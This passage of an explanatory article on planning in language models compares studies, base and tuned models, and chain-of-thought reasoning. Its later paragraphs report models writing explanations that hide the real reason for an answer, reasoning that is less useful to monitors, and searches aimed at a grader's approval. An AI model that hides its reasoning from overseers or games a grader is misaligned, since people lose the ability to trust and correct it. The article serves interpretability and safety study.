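| Maar and colleagues | Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 | Only Qwen3 | Yes, base with instruction-tuned |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 | Only Qwen3 | No, different sizes |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | Yes | One base model, to study how the assistant's point of view develops |
| Arghal and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | No |

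Both comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models suggest that later training strengthens planning already present in the base model. Maar and colleagues found some planning in the base models and generally more in the instruction-tuned ones. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B solved the programming tasks that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. Researchers found a similar pattern when they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, though instruction tuning is a different kind of training.

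Reasoning training doesn't seem necessary for planning a rhyme, and it may not be enough. Gemma 3 27B, which isn't a reasoning model, used the plan at the line break, and Maar and colleagues could steer its base version there too. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B did not use that position. But these models differ in many other ways, and a model has little need for what it learned from long reasoning tasks when it writes a couplet. A better test would look for plans in an agent's activations at checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

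### The chain of thought as a search

A reasoning model can write out in its chain of thought the kind of planning that the Sokoban network does in its activations. The spreadsheet agent might list three places where the total could be, reject one because the file is too old, and open the most promising. If we count the model and its written text as one system, that system searches through options and compares them with the user's goal. In this broader sense, reasoning models optimize in a way that earlier models seldom did.

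The reasoning text seems to affect the model's behaviour. Cutting it off can sharply reduce accuracy, and in the token-replacement experiments, a single "Wait" led the base model to find an error in its count. The decoder's accuracy for the next move also rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, which suggests that GPT-OSS-20B often chose its move while reasoning rather than beforehand.

But text that affects an answer may still leave out the real reason for it. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that justified it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer reasoning models do this too. Maar and colleagues infer that the model must already have the answer before it writes the explanation, in which case the explanation only looks like a search. That is plausible in many cases, but the nudge might instead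 bias each step a little, so that the model reaches the wrong answer only at the end of its reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning text was less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

The hidden arithmetic in Claude shows that written reasoning can also leave out steps. So far, researchers have found only short calculations of this kind, and a long comparison of plans would need many more steps than one forward pass allows. On difficult tasks, most of the search therefore seems more likely to happen in the text, with the activations used to generate and evaluate options.

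Those judgments are the least visible part of the process. A model may write down three options and reject two without writing down the preference that led it to reject them. For example, the small Llama models that learned to prefer safe options argued at length from principles that called for the opposite choice. The list of options may therefore look the same whether the search serves the user's goal, is aimed at the grader's approval or reflects a habit from training.
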